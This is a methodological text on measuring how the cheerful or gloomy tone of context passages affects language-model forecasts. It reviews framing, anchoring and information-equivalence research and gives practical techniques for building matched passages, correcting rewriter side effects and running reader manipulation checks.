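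The choice of task matters a great deal because a reasoning model can solve some framing problems by calculating expected values. Ge and colleagues used three pairs of gambles, one of which offers an 80 percent chance of winning 5,000 or a certain win of 3,500. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, so a model that calculates will take it. In the loss version, the same amounts are losses, so the calculation favours the certain option. In the disease problem, the calculation favours neither option, because both save 200 people on average.

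The loss version also isn't an equivalent description, since losing 5,000 is a different outcome from winning it. This makes the study's consistency score hard to interpret:

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|

Here p is the share of answers that choose a particular option, such as the gamble. An ideal calculator gambles on the gain (p = 1) and accepts the certain loss (p = 0), which gives a score of 1. But someone who takes the certain gain and gambles on the loss, as most of Tversky and Kahneman's students did, also scores 1. A model that gambles both times scores 0. The score therefore can't detect the classic framing effect, which may be why the 360 people in the study looked surprisingly consistent. The correlation between a model's choices and an ideal calculator's is better evidence of the divide between reasoning and conversational models. It was between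 0.86 and 1 for the leading reasoning models and below 0.5 for the leading conversational ones.

Reasoning models look much less stable when there is nothing to calculate. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal disputes. In one, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of savings into a friend's startup, and the odds are described as either a 60 percent chance of a good outcome or a 40 percent chance of not getting one. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain. The frame changed the category of advice in 32.4 percent of cases overall, and in 32.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study. In a follow-up with three models, repeats of the same prompt disagreed only 7.1 percent of the time, so chance explains little of the framing effect.

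Yet only 0.63 percent of cases flipped between yes and no. Almost all the changes (98.1 percent) were to or from "uncertain", most often from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. An experimenter who counted only flips between yes and no would have concluded that framing hardly matters. When the researchers rewrote the prompts to state both probabilities, the rate of change in the follow-up fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the same as from repeating a prompt unchanged.

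*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of frame, in which the question suggests an answer. A model reads someone's account of a legal problem and then answers a question such as "this is not a courts question, correct?" Nine open models got 52 to 61 percent of the yes/no questions right, but none answered every version of even one case correctly.

That zero is less surprising than it may seem, because each case had about 63 versions, and a model that is right 60 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right about once in 100 trillion attempts. Guessing would score about 50 percent, so the models also had little accuracy to lose. The multiple-choice results are more informative. Accuracy was 55 to 62 percent on neutral questions and 70 to 90 percent when the question named the right answer. When the question named a wrong answer, most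 models scored below their neutral level. Averaging over questions that named right and wrong answers would hide most of this, so it is worth reporting both a model's average accuracy and how often it gives the same answer to the same item.

These results suggest that a valence experiment should use a target task that calls for judgement. If the answer is calculable, a reasoning model will probably calculate it, and a null result will show little about how tone affects its judgement elsewhere. The library plan has no calculable answer, and asking for a probability from 0 to 100 can reveal small shifts that a forced yes or no would hide. Adding plans with better and worse prospects would help, because the effect may depend on the chance of success. In Zhang and colleagues' study, loss wording raised the models' risk ratings by 0.54 points on a five-point scale when the chance of success was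 20 percent, but by 0.11 when it was 80 percent.

An experimenter who tests only conversational models may find a large effect that reasoning models don't show. The cleanest comparison, where the provider allows it, is the same model with reasoning switched on and off, because two different models also differ in their training.

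## Separating the effect of tone from the information a passage carries

The valence effect of −18 points for the village hall stories could come from their tone or from the evidence they contain about building delays. If it comes from the evidence, a model that lowers its forecast for the library may be reasoning soundly.

A short calculation shows how much one late project could reasonably matter. Suppose the model's general knowledge is worth a record of *n* similar projects, 60 percent of which finished on time. Adding the hall to that record gives

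forecast after an on-time hall = (0.6*n* + 1)/(*n* + 1)

forecast after a late hall = 0.6*n*/(*n* + 1)

and the two forecasts differ by 1/(*n* + 1). If *n* is 100, the difference is one point, so an 18-point effect would be far too large. If *n* is 4.5, the forecasts are 67 and 49 percent, almost exactly the invented averages of 66 and 48. The same effect could therefore be an error in a model that knows a lot about town building projects and sound reasoning in one that knows little.

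### What a choice of words gives away

Wording can carry information even when the stated facts are identical. People rate ground beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labeled "25% fat". The usual explanation is that "lean" has more pleasant associations. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an alternative, in which people infer from "75% lean" that beef is typically less lean than this, and from "25% fat" that it is typically less fatty. A shopper who makes these inferences has a reason to rate the "75% lean" beef more highly.

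Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argued that much of the framing literature had overlooked this possibility. They call two frames information equivalent if a listener can't infer anything relevant to the choice from which one the speaker uses. Their reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example that people are more likely to mention the success rate of a research team that impresses them, and the failure rate of one that doesn't, even if the two teams have the same record.

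The example of the library's builder can show how large such an inference might be. Suppose half of all builders with an 80 percent on-time record are well run, and people describe 80 percent of the well-run builders but only 40 percent of the badly run ones by their on-time rate, and the rest by their late rate. A listener who hears "80 percent on time" should then put the chance that the builder is well run at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67 percent. If the listener hears "20 percent late" instead, the chance is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 25 percent.

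Anyone can check whether two frames are logically equivalent by reading them, but whether they convey the same information depends on how people talk. Sher and McKenzie have evidence that the choice of frame conveys information in attribute framing, and they regard the question as open for problems like the disease outbreak.

A context passage can also convey unintended information. A model might take the choir's disastrous concert as a sign that the town organises things badly. It might also take a gloomy story in the prompt as a hint that the user wants a cautious answer. An unrelated topic weakens such inferences but doesn't rule them out.

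### Information equivalence in survey experiments

Political scientists have the same problem when they change one detail of an imaginary scenario. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, give a formal version of the requirement. Adapted to passages, it is

*B*(positive passage) = *B*(negative passage)

where *B* stands for the reader's beliefs about everything the experimenter didn't mean to change. Random assignment doesn't guarantee this, because the manipulation itself can change the beliefs.

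Dafoe and colleagues predicted which beliefs would change by imagining a "realistic Bayesian", a reader who knows which features tend to occur together in the real world and updates accordingly. They then asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country developing nuclear weapons. Some read that it was a democracy and others that it was not. The researchers asked about ten background features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and oil reserves, as they were ten years earlier, which the present government could hardly have affected. In the basic version, the democracy label changed the average answer to all ten questions in the predicted direction.

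The researchers compared three remedies:

- Telling readers that the situation was general, and not about a specific country, made little difference.
- Stating the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those features and close relatives, but left large ones on region, wealth, religion, race and oil.
- Making the type of government depend on an accident worked best. An officer shoots the president of a fragile democracy. In one version the president dies and the army takes over, and in the other the president survives and so does the democracy.

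Added details can even worsen the problem. If the scenario is set in the Middle East, a realistic reader infers more about the country's religion from the word "democracy" than they otherwise would. The accident also limits the result to fragile democracies and may create sympathy for a wounded president. To check for sympathy, Dafoe and colleagues wrote a reversed version in which killing a dictator brings democracy, and they found that democracy had a similar effect.

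Context passages can easily use accidents to set their tone. For example, the choir's soloist might catch a cold in the gloomy version and recover just in time for the concert in the cheerful one. Either outcome is very weak evidence about how the town runs its building projects, whereas a concert that fails because nobody booked the hall is evidence about local competence.

### How a model fills in what the prompt leaves out

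Survey respondents have incomes and shopping habits that the experimenter's manipulation can't alter, but a model playing a shopper has only what the prompt states or suggests. Changing one detail of the prompt can therefore change the rest of the imagined situation. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, showed that this can badly distort a simple experiment.

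They chose 40 supermarket products, set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the regular price, and collected 50 answers from GPT-4o-mini for every combination of product and price. They first asked the model to fill in a blank, such as what the product had cost last time, what a rival brand cost, or how many days remained before the product expired. All three figures rose with the stated price. This is a confound, because only the stated price was supposed to change, although the guesses are sensible for a real shop, where expensive juice probably sits beside other expensive juice.

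Gui and Toubia then asked whether the shopper would buy the product. Among 991 people who took a similar survey, purchases fell as the price rose. The model's average demand curve rose with price at first and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

Their explanation is that the prompt is ambiguous. It could mean what a shopper does when an experimenter sets the price at $12, or what shoppers do in places where the price happens to be $12. In causal inference notation, these are P(buy | do(price)) and P(buy | price), and they have different answers. Models learn mostly from text about the second situation.

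One remedy is to state the missing facts. Adding details such as the shopper's age and income improved the demand curve but didn't fix it. When the researchers also stated that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and refused it otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the rival's price, but the prompt drew attention to it. Psychologists use the term "focalism" for this tendency to give too much weight to whatever a question mentions.

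In a further test, Gui and Toubia added facts about the shopper in stages and compared the model's purchase probabilities with those of real people:

| Facts in the prompt | Average error |
|---|---|
| 14 demographic facts | 0.225 |
| The same, plus how readily the person spends money | 0.097 |
| 18 facts, now including impatience and aversion to risk | 0.141 |
| 25 facts, now including environmental attitudes | 0.203 |
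| 30 facts, now including personality | 0.193 |

One well-chosen fact more than halved the error, and the next 15 undid most of the gain.

The other remedy is to reveal the design to the model. A new prompt told the model that the survey drew each price at random from a stated range, and that the customer saw only one price and didn't know about the randomisation. The error fell for every GPT model tested, by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini it fell from 0.532 to 0.397. Both figures are poor, since a model that always answered "50 percent" could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The model's new role may also account for some of the improvement, because the first prompt told it to be a customer and the second told it to be an expert in predicting customers.

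Gui and Toubia want models to predict people, so they can score each remedy against human answers. A valence experiment studies the model itself, and no human average defines the right forecast for the library. The problem is still the same, because a gloomy passage can change what the model assumes about the builder, the weather or the town's finances. Stating those facts in the plan still helps, but it draws attention to them and leaves the model less to judge.

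Revealing the design to the model is riskier here. A prompt that mentions the comparison between gloomy and cheerful passages can let the model infer the hypothesis and shift its answers to fit, which is a demand effect. The answers would also show how the model behaves after a warning, whereas the practical question is how it handles a gloomy email thread without one.

### Anchoring as a test case

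When text that looks irrelevant changes a model's answer, we can ask whether the model had a good reason to use it. This question is simpler to study with anchoring, because a bare number has no tone.

In the classic experiment, people saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimates were 25 and 45. Psychologists summarise such results with the anchoring index:

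index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor)/(high anchor − low anchor)

The anchoring index here is 20/55, or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchors did. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual human range at 0.4 to 0.6.

Some anchoring can be rational. A careful reader who is unsure of the answer should combine their own guess with whatever the anchor reveals:

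estimate = (1 − *w*) × own guess + *w* × anchor, where *w* = *u*²/(*u*² + *v*²)

In this standard formula, *u* is the uncertainty of the reader's own guess and *v* is the unreliability of the anchor as a clue, both expressed as standard deviations. A reader who follows the formula has an anchoring index equal to *w*. A reader who knows the answer has a *u* of zero and ignores the anchor, while one who knows nothing has a very large *u* and more or less repeats it. But the number on a wheel is unrelated to the truth, so *v* is effectively infinite and the rational weight is zero, however little the reader knows.

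In the PsyAgentBench experiments, Bose (2026), *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found both extremes in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. On general-knowledge questions the median index was 0.000. On questions about invented quantities it was between 0.90 and 1.01, whether or not the prompt said that the study was about anchoring.

The second result, about twice the human figure, could reflect an extreme bias. It could also reflect sensible reasoning, since the anchor was the only information the model had about an invented quantity, and using it as the estimate was arguably reasonable. Bose gives the two readings equal weight. The data can't distinguish them, because a rational reader and a biased one would both ignore the anchor when they already know the answer, and both might follow it when they know nothing. Bose suggests testing questions on which the model has partial knowledge,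 where people typically rely partly on the anchor, but has not yet done so.

Openly random numbers are a sharper test, because a rational reader should ignore them even when ignorant. Huang and colleagues used both kinds of anchor on 11 models, asking each question 100 times per condition in most cases. For 60 questions, the model first had to say whether the answer was higher or lower than some figure, such as 2,500 fjords in Norway. For 40 others, an irrelevant sentence about a number came first, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. The table gives the share of questions on which the anchor had a statistically significant and fairly large effect:

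| Model | Anchor in a comparison question | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |

The stronger models responded much less to irrelevant numbers. This is consistent with their treating a comparison question as a hint, since someone who asks about 2,500 fjords presumably chose that figure for a reason. However, the two columns use different questions and thresholds. The baseline for irrelevant numbers also had no added sentence, so some of the effect may come from adding any text.

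Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) removed that last problem in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Their control prompts kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced the number with a string of X's of the same token length. They tested four small models, which answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning. In all four, the number still shifted the average answer towards itself, by between 2 and 20 percent of the range of the options. The number was openly random and gave the models no reason to change their answers, so this part of the effect is a bias.

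*Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted the wheel experiment to six small, older models. The study calculated the probability that each model would give each answer from 0 to 100 percent, then used those probabilities to compute the model's average answer, so it didn't need to sample answers. The summary leaves out the question about African countries, which the models might have memorised. On five similar questions, changing the anchor from 10 to 65 typically raised estimates by 7.17 points, compared with 20 in people. An experimenter could measure the library forecast the same way if the provider reveals token probabilities and the model answers without reasoning first.

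Valencia-Clavijo also measured how much the anchor contributed to the answers by deleting parts of the prompt in every combination. In one model, GPT-Neo, a higher anchor usually raised the estimate but lowered this measured contribution. These results are compatible because the measure averages the change over all 101 possible answers, so it doesn't reflect whether high or low answers became more likely.

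These studies suggest that models make reasonable use of hints and that small models are also influenced by pure noise. The library case resembles Bose's invented quantities because the model has no information about the town beyond the plan. Even a faint clue in the passage could therefore reasonably have a large effect on the forecast.

### Telling evidence from tone

The first precaution is to use unrelated stories whose endings depend on chance events, like the soloist's cold. The experimenter can then add a true sentence to every prompt saying where the passage came from, for example that a program picked it at random from stories about another town. If the effect of the hall stories falls from −18 to −4 with this notice, the model was probably treating them as evidence about the town. If it stays near −18, tone becomes a better explanation.

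Neither result is conclusive. The notice might lead the model to disregard the tone as well as the facts, or to treat the whole exercise as suspect. The model might also fail to act on the notice. When Huang and colleagues told two small models to think carefully before answering, the share of anchored questions rose slightly, from 35 to 37 percent in one and from 40 to 43 percent in the other. It is therefore best to run the experiment both with and without the notice.

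Varying the amount of information about past projects gives a stronger test. The experimenter writes one version of the plan with no information about past work, one with the outcomes of 10 comparable projects, and one with the outcomes of 50. By the formula at the start of this section, one more late project could justify a difference of at most nine points in the second version and two in the third. If the valence effect is still −18 points in the third version, the model can't be using the story soundly. If the effect shrinks as more outcomes are included, the result is harder to interpret, because tone may also matter less when the plan contains firm facts.

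Gui and Toubia's blanks can show what the model assumes after each passage. In a new conversation, the model reads the passage and the plan, then fills in facts that the plan leaves out. Dafoe and colleagues recommend asking about things that the manipulation is likely to suggest, that matter for the outcome, and that the factor under study couldn't really have changed. The builder's past record fits well, since the tone of a story can't alter it. It helps to add a question that has a good and a bad answer but no connection with building. Here are invented averages:

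| Blank to fill in | Hall story, positive / negative | Choir story, positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's past projects that finished on time | 72% / 55% | 70% / 69% |
| Town projects that stayed within budget | 68% / 54% | 66% / 66% |
| Residents who find their neighbours friendly | 75% / 74% | 74% / 73% |

After the gloomy hall story, the model's answers describe a worse builder and worse budgeting but equally friendly neighbours, which suggests that the story affected the forecast through its information rather than its tone. If the friendliness figure had also dropped by 15 points, tone would be the likelier cause. If none of the answers differed and the forecast still fell, tone would again be the likelier cause, though the blanks might have missed the assumption that mattered. The blanks and the forecast need separate conversations because a question about the builder's record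 would make that record more prominent in the forecast.

Some tasks have a correct Bayesian answer, so the experimenter doesn't have to guess what the model knows. Suppose the plan states that 60 percent of such projects finish on time and that an inspector has given this one a good report. It also states that inspectors give good reports to 80 percent of the projects that finish on time and 20 percent of those that don't. The odds of finishing on time are (0.6/0.4) × (0.8/0.2) = 6, so the correct forecast is 6/7, or 86 percent. The passage is about the choir and adds no evidence. If the model answers 86 after the cheerful version and 80 after the gloomy one, the six-point drop is an error. A reasoning model may simply do the calculation, though, so this task should be used alongside the original library plan.

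## Writing and checking matched passages

No writer can produce a perfect mirrored pair, because changing the tone means changing words, and the new words also differ in length, rarity and associations. The practical goal is to keep these other differences small and measure whatever remains.

### What has to match

Some mismatches are easy to count, and others need a reader's judgement:

| Feature | Example of a mismatch | How to measure it |
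|---|---|---|
| Length | The gloomy version is 30 tokens longer | Count words, and count tokens with the tested model's own software |
| Topic and names | Only one version mentions a town council | List people, places, organisations, dates and numbers |
| Sentence structure | Only one version has questions or broken sentences | Count words per sentence, questions and negations |
| Reading difficulty | One version reads like a legal notice | Flesch–Kincaid grade |
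| Word frequency | "Jubilant" in one version, "sad" in the other | Average frequency of the words in a large body of text |
| Concreteness | Mud and crates in one version, hope and loss in the other | Published ratings of words |
| Arousal | Quiet contentment against screaming | Ratings of words and of whole passages |
| Certainty | "Will" against "might" | Count hedging words, and ask readers |
| Grammatical person | "I lost my crop" against "the farmer had a good year" | Count pronouns |
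| Hidden instructions | "Never trust a schedule" | Ask readers whether the passage gives any advice |
| Position in the prompt | A blank line or a label in one condition only | Compare the full prompts automatically, leaving out the passages |

A common word is usually a single token, but a rare one may take three or four, so two 150-word passages can easily differ by 20 tokens. Each model family also splits text differently, so an experimenter needs a separate count for each family tested. The two passages' token counts don't have to match exactly. Rodionov and colleagues saw shorter reasoning after a few hundred irrelevant tokens, so a difference of five is unlikely to matter.

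The usual measure of reading difficulty estimates the American school grade in which a pupil could follow the text:

grade = 0.39 × (words/sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables/words) − 15.59

The Flesch–Kincaid grade depends only on the length of words and sentences. It can't detect short but obscure words, so word frequency needs a separate check.

Certainty and hidden instructions matter especially for the library plan, because the model has to give a probability. A passage full of "perhaps" might lead the model to move its forecast towards 50. A gloomy story whose moral is that plans go wrong is close to direct advice about the forecast. Writers can easily add such morals without meaning to, since unhappy stories tend to end with a lesson.

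Grammatical person caused the confound that Marcusson-Clavertz and colleagues found in Velten's sentences, and it creates a further problem with chatbots. If a gloomy passage is written in the first person, the model may treat the narrator as the user. Its answer could then reflect how it treats an unhappy user rather than how it handles gloomy text. Third-person stories mostly avoid this problem.

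### Word ratings and their limits

Psychologists have published large tables of ratings for single words, known as norms. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, recruited 1,827 people online to rate words on a nine-point scale and collected at least 18 ratings for nearly every word. (A lemma is the dictionary form of a word, such as "sing" for "sang".) Raters first saw a few words chosen to show the full range of the scale, which for valence included "jail" (1.91), "hat" (5.69) and "free" (8.25). Similar norms for concreteness cover about 37,000 words.

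To compare two passages, a program reduces each word to its dictionary form, looks up the ratings and averages them. This works less well for arousal, the measure that has to match, than for valence. When Warriner and colleagues split the raters into halves and compared the two sets of averages, the correlation was 0.91 for valence and 0.69 for arousal.

The norms also show why neutral passages are hard to match. Very pleasant and very unpleasant words both tend to be more arousing than neutral ones, so a neutral passage will usually be calmer than either half of a mirrored pair. Comparing a gloomy passage with a neutral one therefore mixes valence with arousal. But the correlation between valence and arousal is modest, at 0.27 among pleasant words and −0.29 among unpleasant ones, so there are plenty of calm words at both ends. A writer can keep all three passages fairly close in arousal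 by choosing contentment and melancholy over triumph and terror.

Averages of word ratings ignore how the words combine. "He will never be free" scores 8.25 because of "free", although the sentence is bleak. "He is free from jail" is good news, but its two emotional words average 5.08, close to the middle of the scale. The method also misses irony, since "What a wonderful harvest" gets the same score whether the speaker is looking at full crates or rotten ones. Word norms are useful for spotting problems in a draft, but readers have to judge the finished passage.

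### A worked pair

The following cheerful passage is a short version of what an experimenter might write about a harvest. To avoid the problem with rain in the fair story, it hides the good or bad luck inside the fruit:

> Marta picked the last pears on Friday. She cut one open at the kitchen table and found it sweet and white to the core. Her brother tasted a slice and smiled. They carried ten crates to the cellar and hummed on the way.

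Here is a first draft of the gloomy version:

> Marta picked the last pears on Friday. She cut one open at the kitchen table and found it dry and brown to the core. Her brother tasted a slice and frowned. They carried ten crates to the compost and agreed never to trust a hopeful guess again.

The last sentence is longer than its cheerful counterpart and contains a negation. Its worst fault is the hidden instruction, because a model that has just read about the folly of hopeful guesses is about to make a guess. Ending the sentence with "and sighed on the way" repairs all three problems:

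| Feature | Cheerful | Gloomy, first draft | Gloomy, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 43 | 47 | 43 |
| Sentences | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Syllables | 52 | 60 | 52 |
| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 2.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Negations | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Remarks about guesses | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The repaired version differs from the cheerful one in five words out of 43. "Sighed" matches "hummed" better than "wept" would, because humming and sighing are both quiet. "Compost" and "cellar" may still not be equally common. The versions also differ in facts as well as mood, because the family in the gloomy one has lost ten crates of fruit, though that loss has little bearing on a library.

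Averaging word norms would understate the contrast between these two passages. Suppose each passage has 20 rated words. The five that change average 7.5 in the cheerful version and 3 in the gloomy one, and the other 15 average 5.5. The passages would then average 6.0 and 4.9, though readers might well rate them four or five points apart.

### Minimal edits, templates and rewriting by a model

The harvest pair is an example of minimal editing, in which the writer changes as few words as possible. This automatically keeps most features equal and makes every change easy to see. But because the passages differ in only a few words, an apparent effect of tone might be an effect of a particular word, such as "brown" or "compost". Minimal editing also gets harder over 150 words, because a story that turns out badly soon needs different events from one that turns out well.

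*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) used single sentences, where minimal edits work best. It paired 100 pleasant sentences about academia, careers and personal life with 100 unpleasant counterparts. In one pair, the speaker "just got accepted into" or "just got rejected from" a dream PhD programme. Both versions shared a neutral baseline in which the speaker had received an email about the programme. Sharing a baseline is a good idea because any quirk in the neutral sentence affects both comparisons equally.

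Venkatesh measured how each sentence changed the probabilities that three small open models gave to next words such as "congratulations" and "sorry". Good and bad news moved the resulting score in opposite directions, as expected, for 69, 80 and 85 percent of the items, depending on the model. The paper sets the chance level at 50 percent, which is too high. If a model responded only to the topic, its score would move the same way after both sentences, and the figure would be near zero. If two independent coin tosses decided the directions, it would be 25 percent. The result is good evidence against a pure effect of topic. It doesn't establish whether the models responded to valence in general or to particular words such as "rejected", as Venkatesh also notes.

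Several of the published examples break the match:

- A biopsy is "completely benign" in the pleasant version. In the unpleasant one it "came back positive" and the speaker needs further treatment. The bad news has 11 words against seven, adds a fact about treatment, and includes a word that norms would probably count as pleasant.
- A contract is renewed with a pay rise, or it is "not renewed". Only the unpleasant version contains a negation.
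- Good news about finishing a hard hiking trail appears beside bad news about regaining lost weight, so the topic changes along with the valence.

When two versions had different token counts, Venkatesh added blank tokens at the start of the shorter one. Padding equalizes the token counts, but the longer version still contains more information. Padding also requires direct access to the model, so an experimenter using a commercial API has to write versions with the same number of tokens.

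Templates produce many pairs quickly. The writer starts with a sentence such as "[Name] opened the [container] and found the [food] [adjective]" and fills the slots from lists of matched words. Every pair then has the same structure, but the passages also share anything odd about the template, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than five. Carelessly chosen lists also produce nonsense, such as somebody slicing a jar of stale soup.

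Passages written by a language model are more natural and varied, but the instructions given to the model need as much care as the passages. The priming test in *IMPLICITMEMBENCH* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) has a flaw in its instructions. The researchers wanted to know whether a passage on a theme, such as the deep sea, would influence a model's later answers to an unrelated creative task, such as naming a data compression library. A control passage covered a dry subject, such as the Dewey Decimal system for arranging library books.

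Much of the design is careful. Both passages had to be between 130 and 170 words long, and each was followed by the same neutral technical exchange and then the same task. But the prompt that generated the passages specified an "evocative, metaphor-friendly" style with dense imagery for the themed passage, and a technical or neutral tone with little imagery and no metaphors for the control. Because theme and style changed together, if a model proposes more colourful names after the deep-sea passage, either the theme or the metaphorical style could be the cause.

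The scoring partly guarded against this, because the judge model had to look for elements of the theme and ignore generic metaphors. Even so, Qin and colleagues concluded that models were imitating style more than absorbing a theme. A better design would vary style and theme independently, using an evocative and a technical passage for each theme, the deep sea and the Dewey Decimal system. Valence experiments carry the same risk, because a model may write in a more literary style when asked for "a gloomy story" than when asked for "a neutral account".

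### Correcting for a rewriter's side effects

Researchers can instead ask a model to reverse the tone of an existing passage and change nothing else. This is cheap; Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, paid about $60 to have GPT-4o rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. But models also make unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling, and the effects of these changes can be mistaken for effects of valence.

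Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score the quality of answers and help developers train chatbots. They wanted to know how much a single attribute, such as sentiment, changes the score. To deal with the problem of side effects, they rewrote every text twice and compared the two rewrites, leaving out the original.

The same method works for context passages. Let *Y*(*x*) be the average library forecast after passage *x*, and let Re(*x*, +) and Re(*x*, −) be rewrites of *x* in a cheerful and a gloomy tone. If the original passage is gloomy,

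valence effect = *Y*(Re(Re(*x*, +), −)) − *Y*(Re(*x*, +))

and if it is cheerful,

valence effect = *Y*(Re(*x*, −)) − *Y*(Re(Re(*x*, −), +))

The experimenter averages these differences over all the originals. Both terms in each line come from the rewriter, so any habit it applies to everything cancels out.

Reber and colleagues tested the method on an attribute that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One such review, with typos in 30 percent of its words, scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the spelling without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by two points, while comparing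 the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero. Across all the reviews, the estimate from single rewrites became more biased with more typos, but the estimate from double rewrites stayed near zero.

In a valence experiment, the originals might be real emails, with the gloomy ones typed in a hurry. Here are invented average forecasts:

| Passage | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Original gloomy email, with typos | 54 |
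| Cheerful rewrite, spelling corrected | 61 |
| Gloomy rewrite of the cheerful one, spelling corrected | 60 |

The original and the first rewrite differ by seven points, which an experimenter could easily report as an effect of gloom. But the two rewrites differ by only one point. The other six points separate the original from the second rewrite. Both of these emails are gloomy, but only one has typos, so the six points come from the typos or from something else the rewriter changed. Comparing an original with its double rewrite is a useful check because the two should have the same valence, so any gap between them comes from side effects of the rewriting.

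Reber and colleagues proved that the method gives the right answer on average under two main assumptions. One is that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. The other is that the side effects add a fixed amount to the outcome, whatever the valence of the text.

The first assumption fails if the rewriter adds 20 words of sad detail whenever it makes a passage gloomy and adds nothing when it makes one cheerful. The gloomy rewrite is then always longer, and the extra length doesn't cancel. Counting the words added in each direction would reveal this problem. The second assumption fails if typos matter more in an angry email than in a friendly one. The double rewrite would then measure the effect of tone in tidy emails, which may differ from its effect in messy ones.

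The method also can't separate tone from facts. If the first rewrite turns a successful concert into a failed one, the second turns it back, so the comparison includes the effect of the changed event as well as the changed tone. Some rewrites don't make sense. One reviewer gave a film "a 2 instead of a 1" and called it the worst. GPT-4o changed "worst" to "best" but kept the 2, so a model's response to that text might reflect confusion. Reber and colleagues accept that the quality of a rewrite is a matter of judgement, so someone has to read at least a sample.

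### Adjusting for features that nobody listed

A checklist covers only the features its author thought of. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose a statistical way to adjust for the others. They warn that passages written by a model may still contain confounds, because the model has learned which words and ideas occur together. If gloomy stories in its training data tend to involve poor people in cold places, a model asked for a gloomy passage may also make the characters poor and the setting cold.

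Their main example is a survey in which 1,886 voters rated politicians from 0 to 100 after reading short biographies. The question was whether a military background raises the rating, but biographies that mention one also differ in education, family and length. The method has four steps:

1. An open model writes each text, or repeats an existing text word for word.
2. The researchers record the model's internal representation of the text, which is the list of numbers from which it produces the words.
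3. A neural network learns to compress those numbers into a short summary of the other features that affect the ratings.
4. The researchers estimate the effect of a military background while adjusting for that summary.

In simulations, this gave more accurate estimates than earlier methods, which had to learn a representation from the finished text. It assumes what Imai and Nakamura call separability, which means that someone could change the feature of interest without changing the others. That is plausible for a line about military service but less obvious for tone, which runs through every sentence and is hard to change without altering events, word choice or rhythm.

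Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, identify a related danger. A rich representation of a passage includes its tone, so adjusting for the representation can amount to adjusting for the very thing under study. No gloomy passage then has a comparable cheerful one. They prove that if the best possible classifier mistakes the tone of a share *R* of passages, then

share of passages with a predicted chance of being gloomy between *a* and 1 − *a* ≤ *R*/*a*

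If the classifier is wrong about only 1 percent of passages, at most 10 percent have a predicted chance between 0.1 and 0.9, and only those are very useful for comparison. Neubrander and colleagues reduce the problem by hiding words such as "loved" and "hated" before the software learns its representation. This works when the tone comes from a few words, as in the harvest pair, but not when it comes from the plot. Imai and Nakamura designed their estimator to avoid the same problem by building the summary from what predicts the outcome.

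These methods are most useful with hundreds of naturally varied texts. An experimenter with a dozen mirrored pairs will usually gain more from rewriting any bad pairs.

### Asking readers

A manipulation check tests whether the passages differ in the intended way and no other. The most direct way to do this is to have people who don't know the purpose of the experiment rate the passages. Choi and Weber (2026) provide a good model in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*. They took 80 sentences that a language model had produced while they pushed its internal state towards joy or anger, removed all labels, shuffled the sentences and asked three people to rate each one from 1 to 10 for valence and for coherence.

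The raters agreed closely. The share of variation in the scores that came from the sentences, rather than from differences between raters, was 0.95 for valence and 0.86 for coherence. The average valence was 7.29 for the joyful sentences and 1.08 for the angry ones, so the two sets differed in tone as intended.

In Choi and Weber's study, the average coherence was 8.45 for the joyful sentences and 2.43 for the angry ones, many of which were garbled strings of swear words. This didn't undermine their study, because they weren't writing context passages. In a valence experiment, however, the difference would be a serious confound, and readers who rated only valence would miss it. Readers should therefore also rate each passage's arousal, certainty and coherence, and say whether it gives advice or reveals anything about building projects.

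Each reader should see only one version of each pair, because someone who sees both will quickly spot the pattern. It is also safer to put "pleasant" at the high end of the rating scale. Warriner and colleagues put "happy" at 1 and "unhappy" at 9, and later had to reverse about 9 percent of the ratings because they ran opposite to the rest.

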